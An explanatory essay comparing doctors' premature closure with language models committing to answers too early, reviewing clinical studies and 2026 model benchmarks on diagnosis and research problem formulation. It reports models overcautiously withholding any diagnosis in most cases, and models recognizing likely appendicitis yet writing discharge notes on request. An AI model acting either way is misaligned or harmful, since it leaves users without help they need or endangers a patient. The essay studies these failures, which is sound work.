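Doctors often have to treat a patient before they are sure what is wrong. *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) discusses a 44-year-old man who came to hospital with a headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, a biopsy suggested vasculitis (inflamed blood vessels), and his doctors began treatment based on that provisional diagnosis. He felt better, but later scans showed the masses growing. By then his doctors considered vasculitis certain, and his medical notes listed it as a definite diagnosis. Four months after his first visit, a second biopsy found an aggressive brain tumour.

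Newman-Toker thinks it was reasonable to start the treatment, because vasculitis can lead to a stroke. The doctors' mistake was to stop asking what else the man might have. They took his improvement as support for their diagnosis, but steroids also relieve the swelling around a tumour.

Premature closure is the mistake of accepting a diagnosis before gathering enough information or considering the alternatives. UCSF's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence* describes it as treating a working diagnosis as the final one. It is the closest medical counterpart to forced closure in a language model, and doctors were studying it long before reasoning models existed.

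### Anchoring, closure and ending the search

Anchoring and search satisficing are easy to confuse with premature closure. Croskerry (2002), in *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making*, defines anchoring as fixing on particular features of a case too early and then adjusting too little as new information comes in. Search satisficing means stopping the search after finding something.

| Error | What the doctor does |
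|---|---|
| Anchoring | Orders a heart tracing, sees that it is abnormal, and still leans toward anxiety |
| Premature closure | Diagnoses a panic attack and never orders the tracing |
| Search satisficing | Finds and treats a heart attack, but misses the bleeding ulcer she also has |

Anchoring on a first diagnosis and premature closure are different errors, though they often occur together. A doctor can anchor and still keep ordering tests, or can stop the search too early even when the first diagnosis is right. Croskerry writes that anchoring may lead to premature closure, and the two were associated in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study of interns treating simulated patients.

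The best-known evidence that premature closure is common comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005). The researchers examined 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the patients were harmed, and 33 of those died. Mistakes in thinking contributed to 74% of the errors, and organizational problems, such as poor communication, to 65%. Premature closure was the single most common cause, but usually not the only one, since cases with any contributing factors had almost six on average.

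The study started from known errors, so it left out cases in which a doctor settled on a diagnosis after two minutes and was right. It therefore can't show how risky it is to stop early. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended, which made it easier to see where the doctor should have kept looking.

### Misleading features shown early or late

An experiment can avoid both problems. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 12 written cases to 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Each case had three versions, with a misleading feature at the start, at the end or not at all. Each student saw every case once, with four cases in each version. In one case, the patient had cirrhosis of the liver, and the misleading feature was his prostate cancer surgery five years earlier, which might suggest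 that the cancer had come back.

Two experts gave each diagnosis 1 point if it was right, 0.5 if partly right and 0 if wrong. A computer recorded how long the students spent on each part of the case.

| Misleading feature | Mean accuracy | Diagnoses that matched the misleading feature | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 13% | 0.490 |
| At the start | 0.11 | 33% | 0.436 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 30% | 0.463 |

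A misleading feature at the start cut accuracy by more than half and reading time by 11%, or about 8 seconds in a 150-word case. Reading time fell most for the physical examination, which came after the patient's history, as we would expect if many students had already settled on a diagnosis. At least for features that come early, the results count against another possibility Al Essa and colleagues had considered, that a misleading feature slows people down because they have to weigh competing diagnoses.

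The evidence for premature closure is still indirect. The difference in accuracy between early and late features was not statistically significant, and students may have read faster because they were looking only for facts that confirmed their first idea. The instructions also encouraged them to stop early by telling them to imagine a busy emergency room, work as quickly as possible and remember that "the first impression is often correct".

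### Confidence, knowledge and ordinary inference

Al Essa and colleagues see premature closure as a result of a doctor's confidence in an early but wrong idea caused by misleading information, rather than as a separate bias. They think people are susceptible because they lack knowledge, especially of the findings that distinguish similar diseases. They cite their earlier experiments, in which misleading features did not affect doctors who had this knowledge.

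Graber and colleagues, by contrast, found that faulty or inadequate knowledge was an uncommon cause of error. Both findings could be right, since Graber's cases involved qualified internists, while the students got only 27% of the marks even with no misleading feature. A reviewer might also not record a knowledge gap when a doctor knows both diseases well but doesn't know the one finding that separates them.

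Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, offers a simpler explanation. Students can't know that a feature is misleading, and earlier prostate cancer should make them think a return of the cancer is more likely. A program that calculated the probabilities correctly would shift the same way, and Norman reports confirming this with an AI model on the cirrhosis case. Such a program would reach the same result wherever the feature appeared. Norman's explanation fits the accuracy figures fairly well, but it doesn't explain why students read faster when the feature came first.

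According to Norman, there is also little evidence that teaching people to recognize particular biases reduces diagnostic errors. Reviewers can't even agree on which biases are present in a case. If Norman and Al Essa et al. are right, a student will gain more from learning to distinguish cirrhosis from cancer that has spread to the liver than from learning the term "premature closure".

### Five models on four tests

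In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) apply the term to language models. They count a reply as premature closure if the model gives an answer or advice when it would have been safer to ask for more information, abstain, refuse or send the patient for urgent care.

The study used two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MedQA from the United States and AfriMed-QA from African medical schools, and removed the correct option from half the questions. It also used 861 conversations from HealthBench, a collection with grading criteria written by doctors, and 191 requests that doctors designed to provoke unsafe answers. Each cell gives the rate of premature closure with an ordinary prompt, then with a prompt that stressed safety.

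| Model | Adversarial requests | HealthBench | MedQA, no right option | AfriMed-QA, no right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% → 51% | 25% → 19% | 81% → 65% | 82% → 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% → 54% | 21% → 16% | 64% → 42% | 68% → 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% → 62% | 34% → 28% | 55% → 48% | 53% → 45% |
| Grok 3 | 90% → 76% | 24% → 16% | 75% → 29% | 73% → 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91% → 82% | 45% → 38% | 78% → 53% | 74% → 48% |

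The ordinary exam prompt allowed the models to abstain, but they picked an option on 53% to 82% of the questions that had no correct option.

With the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the altered exam questions and best on the adversarial requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the exam questions and second worst on HealthBench. Chance is unlikely to explain these reversals, because the five models ranked in the same order on both exams. If one general tendency to commit too soon explained the results, the order should have stayed roughly the same on the other tests too. DeepSeek R1 comes closest to showing such a tendency, with the worst results on both open-ended tests and the second worst on both exams.

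The tests also measure different failures. When an exam question omits the correct option, the model has all the facts about the patient but wrongly settles for the nearest option. In one adversarial request, a five-year-old has the classic signs of appendicitis, and the user asks for notes discharging the child with antibiotics. Some models recognized the likely appendicitis and wrote the notes anyway, which is a failure to refuse an unsafe instruction rather than premature closure.

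HealthBench is closer to the medical meaning of premature closure. When a user left out important details and nothing sounded dangerous, the models answered without asking for them 73% to 96% of the time. When the conversation contained signs of an emergency, the rate of premature closure was 5% to 36%. Handler and colleagues suggest that models have learned to react to explicit danger but not to missing information.

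The scoring was strict for low-risk conversations, counting any direct answer without a clarifying question as premature closure. For a patient with recurring hand tremors, Grok 3 listed many possible causes, gave some interim advice and recommended follow-up care. Handler and colleagues cite this as an example, although listing many possible causes is nearly the opposite of settling on one. The ordinary prompt also included a request for a "clear, direct" response.

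The overall HealthBench rates of premature closure, 21% to 45%, look too low. They include 250 conversations, out of 861, in which the user had given enough information that a direct answer could not count as premature closure. Without those conversations, the rates would be about 29% to 63%.

GPT-5.4, the main judge of the open-ended replies, had the lowest rate on HealthBench, possibly because it favoured its own replies. That bias can't explain why Claude did best on the adversarial requests.

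### Models that have to order the tests

In Handler and colleagues' tests, the models reply to whatever the user has written. A doctor also has to decide what to find out. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, using 20 difficult blood cancer cases that a haematologist wrote for the study. Each case had three rounds, from the first visit to the long-term treatment plan. At every turn, a model could request one piece of information or commit to a diagnosis and treatment.

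The 32 models made an average of 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when the genetic results that determine treatment became available. Models that obtained more of the information scored higher overall (a correlation of 0.69). More capable models may be better at both asking and diagnosing, so this correlation doesn't show that asking more would have helped the others.

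Braitsch and colleagues name search satisficing, anchoring and premature closure as the dominant failures. The number of requests is better evidence for this than their analysis of the models' written reasoning. A judge model found reasoning errors in only 8.8% of the 1,008 reasoning traces, while 58% of third-round diagnoses were not fully correct. But the judge's list of errors left out incomplete testing, the most visible problem, so the judge could not record it.

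The evidence of anchoring is also weaker than it looks. When a model's first-round diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, its third-round diagnosis was still not fully correct 66% of the time. But the third round required a more precise answer. In one case, models correctly changed their diagnosis from a bone-marrow disorder to leukaemia but lost marks for not giving the full genetic subtype.

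The researchers suggest that models and medical students stop asking questions partly because they have learned mostly from complete cases, where someone has already gathered the facts. The researchers didn't test this explanation, which is close to the argument that training on checkable questions leaves out part of the work.

### Knowing when the evidence is sufficient

A diagnosis is premature if it is made before there is enough evidence for it. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, marked the point at which the evidence was enough in each of 1,050 cases taken from medical journals. The model being tested receives the facts one at a time, about 26 per case, and after each one it either waits or submits one of ten diagnoses, which ends the case. Three AI models independently marked the earliest fact at which only the right diagnosis still fitted, and the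 researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed.

They ran seven models with extended reasoning off and on. These are the results for five of them, with accuracy measured over the cases the model answered:

| Model | Submitted too early, off → on | Accuracy, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% → 99.7% | 10.9% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% → 99.6% | 59.2% → 13.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% → 99.6% | 55.4% → 17.3% |
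| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% → 94.1% | 72.9% → 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% → 97.3% | 70.5% → 28.5% |

With reasoning on, the three older Qwen models scored little better than the 10% expected from random guessing. They must often have submitted a diagnosis after learning only a few facts.

The test magnifies any tendency to answer early, because the model gets another chance to answer after every fact. If the evidence becomes sufficient at the fifteenth fact, a model with a 20% chance of answering at each earlier one will answer too early 96% of the time. Even so, reasoning made most of these models far more likely to commit to an answer. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models stated their confidence more accurately than ordinary ones when the questions were complete. In Feng and colleagues' cases, reasoning made all seven models' confidence less accurate when they answered.

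Some models had the opposite problem. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted a diagnosis too early in only 11% of cases, but in 60% it never gave one, even after seeing every fact. Doctors who keep delaying a diagnosis to order another test can also harm patients.

To test whether early answers caused the errors, the researchers blocked every submission until the evidence was sufficient and then let the model decide for itself. Among cases that a model had originally answered too early, its accuracy rose by 30 to 48 percentage points, so the models had much of the knowledge they needed. Clinics can't use this remedy because nobody there can identify in advance the point at which the evidence becomes sufficient.

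### The second diagnosis

Patients often have more than one illness, so a correct diagnosis may still be incomplete. Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues' *CLIMB* (2026) tested six models on simulated patients, built from two medical sources, who had one to four conditions. A model could ask each patient up to 20 questions and then had to name all of the patient's conditions from a list. No model found the exact set for more than 10% of the patients from either source. Among patients from one source, GPT-5.6 found the exact set for 27% of those with one condition, 6% of those with two and none of those with three or four.

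A model loses points on these scores if it misses a condition or adds even one wrong one. GPT-5.6 gave exactly the right answer only 30% of the time, even with the complete record of a patient who had one condition. Naming too many conditions is a different error from settling too quickly on one.

To study how a second diagnosis is missed, the researchers created patients with two equally severe conditions and opened the interview with symptoms of one of them. GPT-5.6 found that condition about twice as often as the other, despite instructions not to stop at one diagnosis. When the researchers replaced two of the opening symptoms with two that both conditions cause, the model found the second condition in 51% of patients, up from 37%, but found both in only 32%, up from 27%.

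Stopping early was not the main cause, although this looks like search satisficing. When the researchers made GPT-5.6 continue to 20 questions, it found an average of only 1.3 of the two conditions, and the extra questions mostly led it to add wrong diagnoses. Its questions also yielded less information than those of a simple decision tree. Giving it the answers to the tree's questions, or the whole record, did not close the gap, so it was also poor at using the evidence it had.

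Blocking early answers helped much more in Feng and colleagues' cases, where the model was given the facts whether or not it would have asked for them. A model that has to choose its own questions can use the extra time to ask the wrong ones.

### What doctors and models have in common

Both the students and the models gave too much weight to misleading evidence. In 318 of Feng and colleagues' cases, strongly misleading evidence lowered a model's accuracy by up to 27 points more than weakly misleading evidence did. Changing only the order of the early facts altered 29% to 53% of the final outcomes.

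That result also bears on Norman's explanation. A program that calculates probabilities correctly will reach the same probabilities after seeing the same facts in any order. When a model had not yet answered by the point of sufficient evidence under either order, the probabilities it gave the ten diagnoses barely differed between the orders, but the outcomes often did. The order seems to have affected the model's decision to answer more than the probabilities it gave.

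The students and the models differ in how much they think before answering early. Students who saw a misleading feature first spent less time on the case. Feng and colleagues' models answered sooner when they reasoned at greater length, and Braitsch and colleagues' models wrote longer reasoning in the third round while requesting less information. A doctor may stop because they are tired or the waiting room is full, but those pressures can't explain why a model stops.

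None of these studies isolates RLVR as the cause of premature closure in models. Handler and colleagues, Braitsch and colleagues, and Kesmen and colleagues all tested finished models. Feng and colleagues came closest by comparing results with reasoning on and off, but switching reasoning on doesn't change how a model was trained, and the model could have learned the same habit by imitating reasoning traces. Researchers could test RLVR's effect by giving the same cases to copies of an open model, such as Tülu 3 or Olmo 3, from before and after RLVR.

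Doctors made these errors without any such training, so premature closure in a model is not in itself a sign of RLVR.

### Remedies for doctors, tried on models

Newman-Toker recommends that doctors pause before acting and ask what else a condition could be, record how certain they are of each diagnosis, and write "not yet diagnosed" when they don't know. He doubts that general training about biases would have helped the man with the brain tumour.

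A general warning had a limited effect on models too. In a safety prompt, Handler and colleagues instructed the models to abstain on exam questions unless they were highly confident. On questions with no right option, the rate of wrong choices fell from about 70% to 48% on average. Accuracy on the unaltered questions fell by only about one percentage point for four of the models, but by more for Grok 3, which improved most. For the open-ended tests, they instructed the models to express uncertainty and to recommend immediate care where necessary, and the rate of premature closure fell by 4 to 8 points on HealthBench and by 9 to 20 on the adversarial requests. When the user had given enough information, the prompt didn't make the models ask needless questions or send more people for care.

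Recording certainty is less promising for models unless their confidence becomes more reliable. In Feng and colleagues' tests, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 40 to 90 percentage points with reasoning enabled, so a rule that released only confident diagnoses would let many wrong ones through.

Feng and colleagues improved diagnostic accuracy by combining a review step with better knowledge. In their system, a separate call to the same model reviews each proposed diagnosis. The reviewer must explain which findings rule out the alternatives and quote them exactly from the patient's record. Both calls can also consult a collection of findings that distinguish similar diseases, drawn from other published cases. Accuracy rose by 12 to 51 percentage points across five models. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the most, from 34% to 85%, mainly because it now gave a diagnosis in most of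 the cases it had left unanswered.

The researchers then removed one part at a time on a sample of 200 cases. The table gives the share of cases in which each model submitted too early.

| Model | Full system | Without the reference collection | Without the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15.0% | 47.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18.0% | 63.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 39.5% | 23.0% |
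| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.5% | 46.5% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.0% | 9.0% | 18.0% |

The reference collection prevented far more early answers than the reviewer did for every model except Claude, which seldom answered too early. This agrees with Al Essa and colleagues' view that knowing what separates similar diseases protects people from settling on a diagnosis too soon. A reviewer without that knowledge seems to approve many of the model's premature diagnoses.

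The system has an easier task than a doctor because it chooses from ten listed diagnoses and receives every fact without ordering tests. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Kesmen and colleagues tested whether a reference collection would help a model ask better questions or find a second illness.

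## Formulating the problem before solving it

A doctor looking for a diagnosis knows what kind of answer she needs, but a hospital manager who has to "reduce waiting times" may not. Patients may be waiting because surgeons' time goes to waste, because the wards are full, or because family doctors refer people who don't need a specialist, and each cause calls for different work. The manager first has to formulate the problem by deciding what the goal is, which facts matter and how to tell whether a solution has worked.

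### Where well-defined problems come from

Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) lists six marks of a well-structured problem. The first, a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it, is very close to the definition of a checkable question. The solver must also be able to represent the starting point, the goal and everything in between, know which moves are available, take in what it learns along the way, and predict accurately how the world will respond. All of this must take a practical amount of computation.

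Designing a house has almost none of these marks. At the start, an architect has no definite test of a good design and no complete list of possible shapes and materials. Drawings and models only partly predict how the building will perform, and Simon notes that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked. Even chess is less well structured than it looks. Choosing one move can be a well-defined calculation, but over a whole game a player must keep redefining the problem as the opponent replies.

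Simon concluded that most problems in the world are ill-structured and become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. He accepted that much of the effort of problem solving goes into this preparation. But he saw no sharp boundary between the two kinds of problem, and no reason to think that AI systems would need a new kind of process for ill-structured ones. He thought a program that solves hard problems could also learn to structure them.

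Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, were more pessimistic about social policy. They called its problems "wicked", unlike the "tame" problems that science had developed to deal with. Nobody can describe a wicked problem definitively, and people who disagree about what is fair will disagree about what counts as solving it. Rittel and Webber gave ten characteristics of such problems, which FoAM summarizes. One is that the work has no definite end. Another is that every attempt counts, because planners can't learn by trial and error. A city can't build several versions of a motorway to find the best one, whereas DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from 16 attempts at each question.

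Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, called this stage "problem setting" in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). It is when professionals choose what to pay attention to and how to frame it. Engineers have good methods for building a road once they know which road to build. Deciding which one involves money, land and politics, and if the new road ruins a neighbourhood, the engineers have to reconsider what the problem was.

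### Art students who looked for a problem

The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied problem formulation at an art school in Chicago in the 1960s. Sawyer, in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, describes how 31 students came one at a time to a studio with 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. (Csikszentmihalyi later gave the number as 30.) Each student chose some of the objects, arranged them on a table and had an hour to make a drawing.

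About half the students quickly chose their objects and sketched an outline, then spent the rest of the hour developing it. The others handled the objects, rearranged them, erased their work and started again, some for as long as 50 minutes. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi called this second approach "problem finding".

The researchers also photographed each drawing every three minutes. Csikszentmihalyi (2014) recalls in *The Systems Model of Creativity* that some finished drawings were recognizable from the first strokes of charcoal, while others looked nothing like their beginnings. Experts rated the drawings that had changed as more original and more valuable.

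Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the students. Those who had taken the problem-finding approach were much more successful as artists, and eight of the 11 who had done the least problem finding had left art. Sawyer calls these findings decisive, which is too strong for a study of 31 people who chose how they worked. Students who cared more about art might have both experimented longer in the studio and stayed longer in the career.

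A follow-up eighteen years after graduation also complicates the result. Csikszentmihalyi found some of the most promising students selling real estate or renovating houses. The women had outscored the men on creativity tests and been rated higher by their teachers, but none of them was exhibiting or known professionally, while at least half a dozen of the men were becoming established. Artistic success also depends on luck. Kovar (1983), in *The Relationship of Perceptual-Cognitive, Affective and Bio-Social Factors to Artistic Success*, gives the example of Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick*, which few people admired until the twentieth century. The ratings of the drawings are therefore better evidence for problem finding than the students' careers are.

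Csikszentmihalyi and Simon later argued about whether problem finding is a separate ability from problem solving. Simon had written a program that, given the right data, rediscovered the elliptical orbits of the planets and other scientific results within minutes. He concluded that creativity was nothing more than fast problem solving. Csikszentmihalyi replied that Simon had turned a discovered problem into a presented one, because he gave his program the relevant information and a method, whereas the original scientists had to work out which information was relevant. The same objection applies to a reasoning model's score on a mathematics exam, since the examiners have already chosen the questions and the facts to supply.

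### One complaint and three checkable tasks

The hospital manager's instruction could lead to at least three tasks for a model.

| What the manager thinks is wrong | Task for the model | Automatic test |
|---|---|---|
| The average patient waits too long | Order the waiting list to minimize the average wait | A program calculates the average |
| The patients who suffer most from delay wait too long | Order the list to minimize the total harm from waiting | A program adds up the harm, using an estimate for each condition |
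| Operations are cancelled because the beds are full | Predict which patients will be well enough to leave but have nobody to care for them at home | A program compares the predictions with hospital records |

The first two tasks use the same waiting list but can have opposite answers. Suppose 20 people need cataract surgery and five need a new hip, and the surgical team can do either four cataract operations or one hip replacement a day. Each extra day of waiting does ten times as much harm to a hip patient as to a cataract patient.

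| Order of operations | Average day of treatment | Total harm (one cataract patient waiting one day = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cataracts first | 4 | 460 |
| Hips first | 7 | 310 |

A model trained on the first task would learn to put the cataracts first, and one trained on the second would learn to put the hips first, and both would earn full marks. If the third diagnosis is right, neither schedule will help much, because the hospital will keep cancelling operations for lack of beds.

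Choosing between the tasks takes both a factual judgement and a value judgement. The manager can investigate whether full wards cause the cancellations, but records can't settle whether the hospital should care more about the average wait or the harm done to a few people. Policy analysts have systematic procedures for this stage, which Dunn calls problem structuring in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*.

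A useful adviser would ask where in the process patients wait and how often the hospital cancels operations, then propose a formulation of the problem and explain what it leaves out. Asking what the manager meant isn't enough, because the manager may not have thought beyond the instruction.

### A skill left untrained or made worse

A model could train on all three hospital tasks without practising how to choose between them. In the circle problem used earlier to illustrate RLVR, the question supplies the goal, the relevant facts and the test of success, so the model never has to consider whether c is worth finding. Problems with a deleted fact train the model to notice a gap, but someone else still sets the goal.

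RLVR trains one part of formulation. To solve a hard problem, a model often has to turn it into a different one, for example by completing the square or by proving a simpler statement first. Simon made a similar point about proving theorems, where a solver may succeed by introducing a representation that the original statement didn't contain. But the model makes these choices to reach a goal it can't change.

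It doesn't follow that RLVR makes a model worse at questioning goals. A clinic manager might ask for a scheduling program when the clinic's reminder letters are arriving after the appointment date, and the model might simply list programs. The model may never have been good at noticing such problems, and RLVR may not have changed that. Or it may have noticed them more often before RLVR trained it to do the task as stated.

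Comparing copies of a model from before and after RLVR would help here too. The two should do about equally well if the skill is only untrained, and the later copy should do worse if training has damaged it. The later copy could also do better, because a stronger reasoner may be more likely to work out that a letter can't serve as a reminder if it arrives late.

If a skill is missing from the training, developers can add practice in it and leave the rest of the training unchanged. If the existing reward is weakening the skill, they also have to change that reward or balance it with something else.

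There is some reason to suspect that RLVR harms problem formulation, given the loss of abstention and the tendency Lu and colleagues saw to solve a whole problem instead of filling a gap. But neither result involves a badly framed goal. The 2026 studies of problem formulation mostly compare finished models with people, so they can show where models are weak but not whether RLVR caused the weakness.

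### Proposals compared with the next year's papers

Much of this work concerns "research taste", the judgement of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the published literature of four computer science fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write research proposals. The researchers compared the proposals with about 11,600 papers that people in those fields published between January and August 2026. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals across all the experiments.

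A judge model compared each paper with the most similar proposals and recorded whether they had the same problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The researchers also measured how often the human papers matched one another. On average, the models' proposals reached 18% of that human level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble deciding how to pursue a problem than knowing what to work on. That would count against the hypothesis, since training on given problems should make models good at methods and poor at choosing problems.

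Their detailed figures support this conclusion less than it seems. The table covers the case where the researchers assigned each proposal a topic. It shows the share of 2026 papers that found a match on each point, averaged here over the four fields.

| Compared with the 2026 papers | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 24.3% | 35.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
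| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 7.1% | 13.7% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 2.4% | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Both models matched the papers' problems more often than their approaches, but so did other human papers, because an approach is more specific than a problem. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this. Llama matched problems at 29% of the human rate and approaches at 31%, which is no real difference. DeepSeek reached 10% of the human rate on problems, 7% on approaches and 2% on plans. Even its rate on problems is too low to show that it had mastered choosing what to work on.

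The models also covered the field's directions mainly when the researchers assigned them. In automated research, the human papers dealt with 200 kinds of task. DeepSeek's proposals covered 125 when each had an assigned topic, and 192 when the model could also consult earlier proposals. When it chose freely, it covered only 36. The comparison is partly unfair, because a single model will range less widely than a thousand groups of researchers. Still, the results suggest that models remain weak at choosing a direction without help.

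Agreement with human researchers also isn't the same as good taste, since a promising problem that everyone has overlooked wouldn't match any of their work. To test for this, 11 experienced reviewers rated 192 documents, half proposals and half human papers, without knowing which were which. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Documents | Overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 49.5 | 70.7 |
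| Proposals that matched a human paper | 39.2 | 54.2 |
| Proposals that matched none | 37.9 | 46.6 |

The reviewers expected the unmatched proposals to succeed least often, which is some evidence that these were weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. But they gave these proposals almost the same overall ratings as the matched ones. The reviewers also guessed correctly that a proposal came from an AI 86% of the time, so they may have marked some down for that reason.

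Individual models that matched more human ideas did not always produce better proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, but reviewers rated the contribution of its proposals at 63.5, compared with 54.0 for the human papers.

### Choosing the next step in a project

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, used a smaller and simpler test. They took 19 machine learning papers from the winter of 2025–26 and described each project's goal and results to a model. The model then chose between two next steps, one recommended in the paper and one from a similar paper. In one project, researchers had trained a search agent to answer questions about biomedical papers. They recommended giving the agent tools that scientists use, such as following citations.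 The alternative was to let experts approve or redirect the agent's decisions.

Each of eight models saw all 80 such pairs in both orders. The models chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, and the other direction both times in 15.0% to 36.2%. In the rest, the choice changed with the order. A model that picked at random would choose the authors' direction both times in 25% of pairs.

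On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently preferred the alternative to the original researchers' direction. Most of these preferences held when Trehan and Chopra instead asked which direction the researchers would be more likely to choose.

This doesn't show that the models' taste is worse than people's. In a pilot study, ten people made 95 choices on 23 of the pairs and picked the authors' direction 61% of the time. Each person saw a pair in only one order. Trehan and Chopra's ranges imply that each model picked the authors' direction between 54% and 76% of the time in a single order, so the people's 61% falls within that range. The comparison is rough, because the people saw fewer pairs and could decline to choose.

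Trehan and Chopra rightly don't treat the authors' choices as correct answers, since authors may recommend whatever they have the money or equipment to do next. The test also leaves out the hardest part of formulation, thinking of a sensible direction, because the model receives two.

### Stating a theorem and proving it

Theoretical computer science allows a more exact comparison, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. *FormalTCS* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) took one central theorem from each of 143 recent conference papers. In one task, models had to translate the theorem's statement from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean. In another, they had to prove a Lean statement written by experts. They had eight attempts at each.

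The best model, Claude Opus 5, correctly stated 11.2% of the theorems and proved 28.7% of those given to it already stated. Wang and colleagues think models struggle to identify the right mathematical objects, assumptions and logical structure. In Simon's terms, models were worse at preparing these problems for a solver than at solving them once prepared, as the hypothesis predicts.

The scoring probably exaggerates the difference. A statement counted as correct only if a program could prove it equivalent to the experts' version, and the program can fail to find a proof that exists. The experts had also chosen the theorem beforehand, so the task tests stating a problem precisely more than choosing one.

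To test that choice, Wang and colleagues built a system from three copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. One proposed a claim, the second stated it in Lean, and the third judged whether it was new enough to keep. The system produced 64 claims. Experts discarded those that were already known, unoriginal or of little value, and only six passed both this review and the final check of their proofs.

The paper attributes this result to limited research taste, and six out of 64 is a low rate. But it gives no figure for human researchers, and many of their first ideas also turn out to be known or dull. The system could also propose only claims that it managed to state in Lean within three rounds of corrections, so it would have discarded a new question that nobody yet knows how to state precisely.

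Software built around a model can supply some of the missing judgement. *SGHA* (Gharat and Komiyama, 2026) describes a system that searches a collection of papers for patterns that suggest an open problem, such as a method that relies on an assumption another paper shows to fail. The system states each problem with its assumptions, objective, test of success and remaining ambiguities. If the evidence is weak, it reports that instead of listing problems.

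The system uses a 9-billion-parameter model with no special training. From 1,250 papers it produced 15 groups of problems, and five judge models rated these above an earlier system's ideas on all but one criterion. The judges rated how well the problems were stated, not whether they were worth solving. People had also decided in advance which patterns the system should look for. Even so, a small model can handle much of the task of stating a research problem if it has a good procedure to follow.

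### Training models to pose their own problems

One reply to the hypothesis is that developers can also train formulation, by rewarding a model for posing problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues did this in *Absolute Zero* (2025) by training one model to propose tasks and solve them, without human-written training questions.

1. The model, acting as proposer, writes a short computer program and an input for it.
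2. A computer runs the program to obtain the output. It rejects programs that crash or that give different outputs when run again on the same input.
3. The model, acting as solver, sees part of this information and must supply the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. The computer checks the solver's answer and gives the usual right-or-wrong reward.

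The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

proposer's reward = 1 − solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver never succeeds

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 if the solver succeeds on one attempt in eight, and 0.5 if it succeeds on four. It receives nothing for a task that the solver always or never gets right. The proposer therefore learns to write tasks that the solver can only just do, which are also the tasks that teach the solver most. Zhao and colleagues reported that their models did better overall on mathematics and programming than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected questions.

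This is real practice in posing problems, but only in one respect, because the reward depends on how hard a task is for the solver and not on whether anyone would want it solved. Suppose one program doubles every third number in a list and returns the remainder after dividing the total by 17, while another finds the quickest route for an ambulance. If the solver succeeds equally often on both, the proposer gets the same reward for each.

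The second step also excludes most questions that lack a usable answer key. Every task must be a program whose output a computer can calculate, so the proposer can't ask whether a hospital should care more about the average wait or about the patients in most pain. The method also leaves out tasks that the solver ought to reject as badly framed. It produces an unlimited supply of checkable questions, and if RLVR does encourage forced closure, training on more of them could strengthen that tendency.

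Developers could reward proposals for something other than difficulty. For example, they could reward a proposal when it matches work that researchers later publish, as Zhong and colleagues' comparison suggests. But a model could earn that reward by predicting research fashions, and Llama 4 Scout's low ratings show that matching other people's ideas doesn't make a proposal good. Citation counts have a similar weakness because they partly reflect the prestige of the author and the journal, as Trehan and Chopra point out.

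A panel of experts could rate the proposals instead, much as the art experts rated the students' drawings. That would reward originality and importance directly, but the ratings would be slow and expensive to collect and would depend on who sits on the panel. For the hospital, including some patients on the panel would also help.

### Who sets the priorities in automated research

AI companies now use their own models for a growing share of their research, but they describe people as choosing the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". Anthropic reported the same month that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research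 and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

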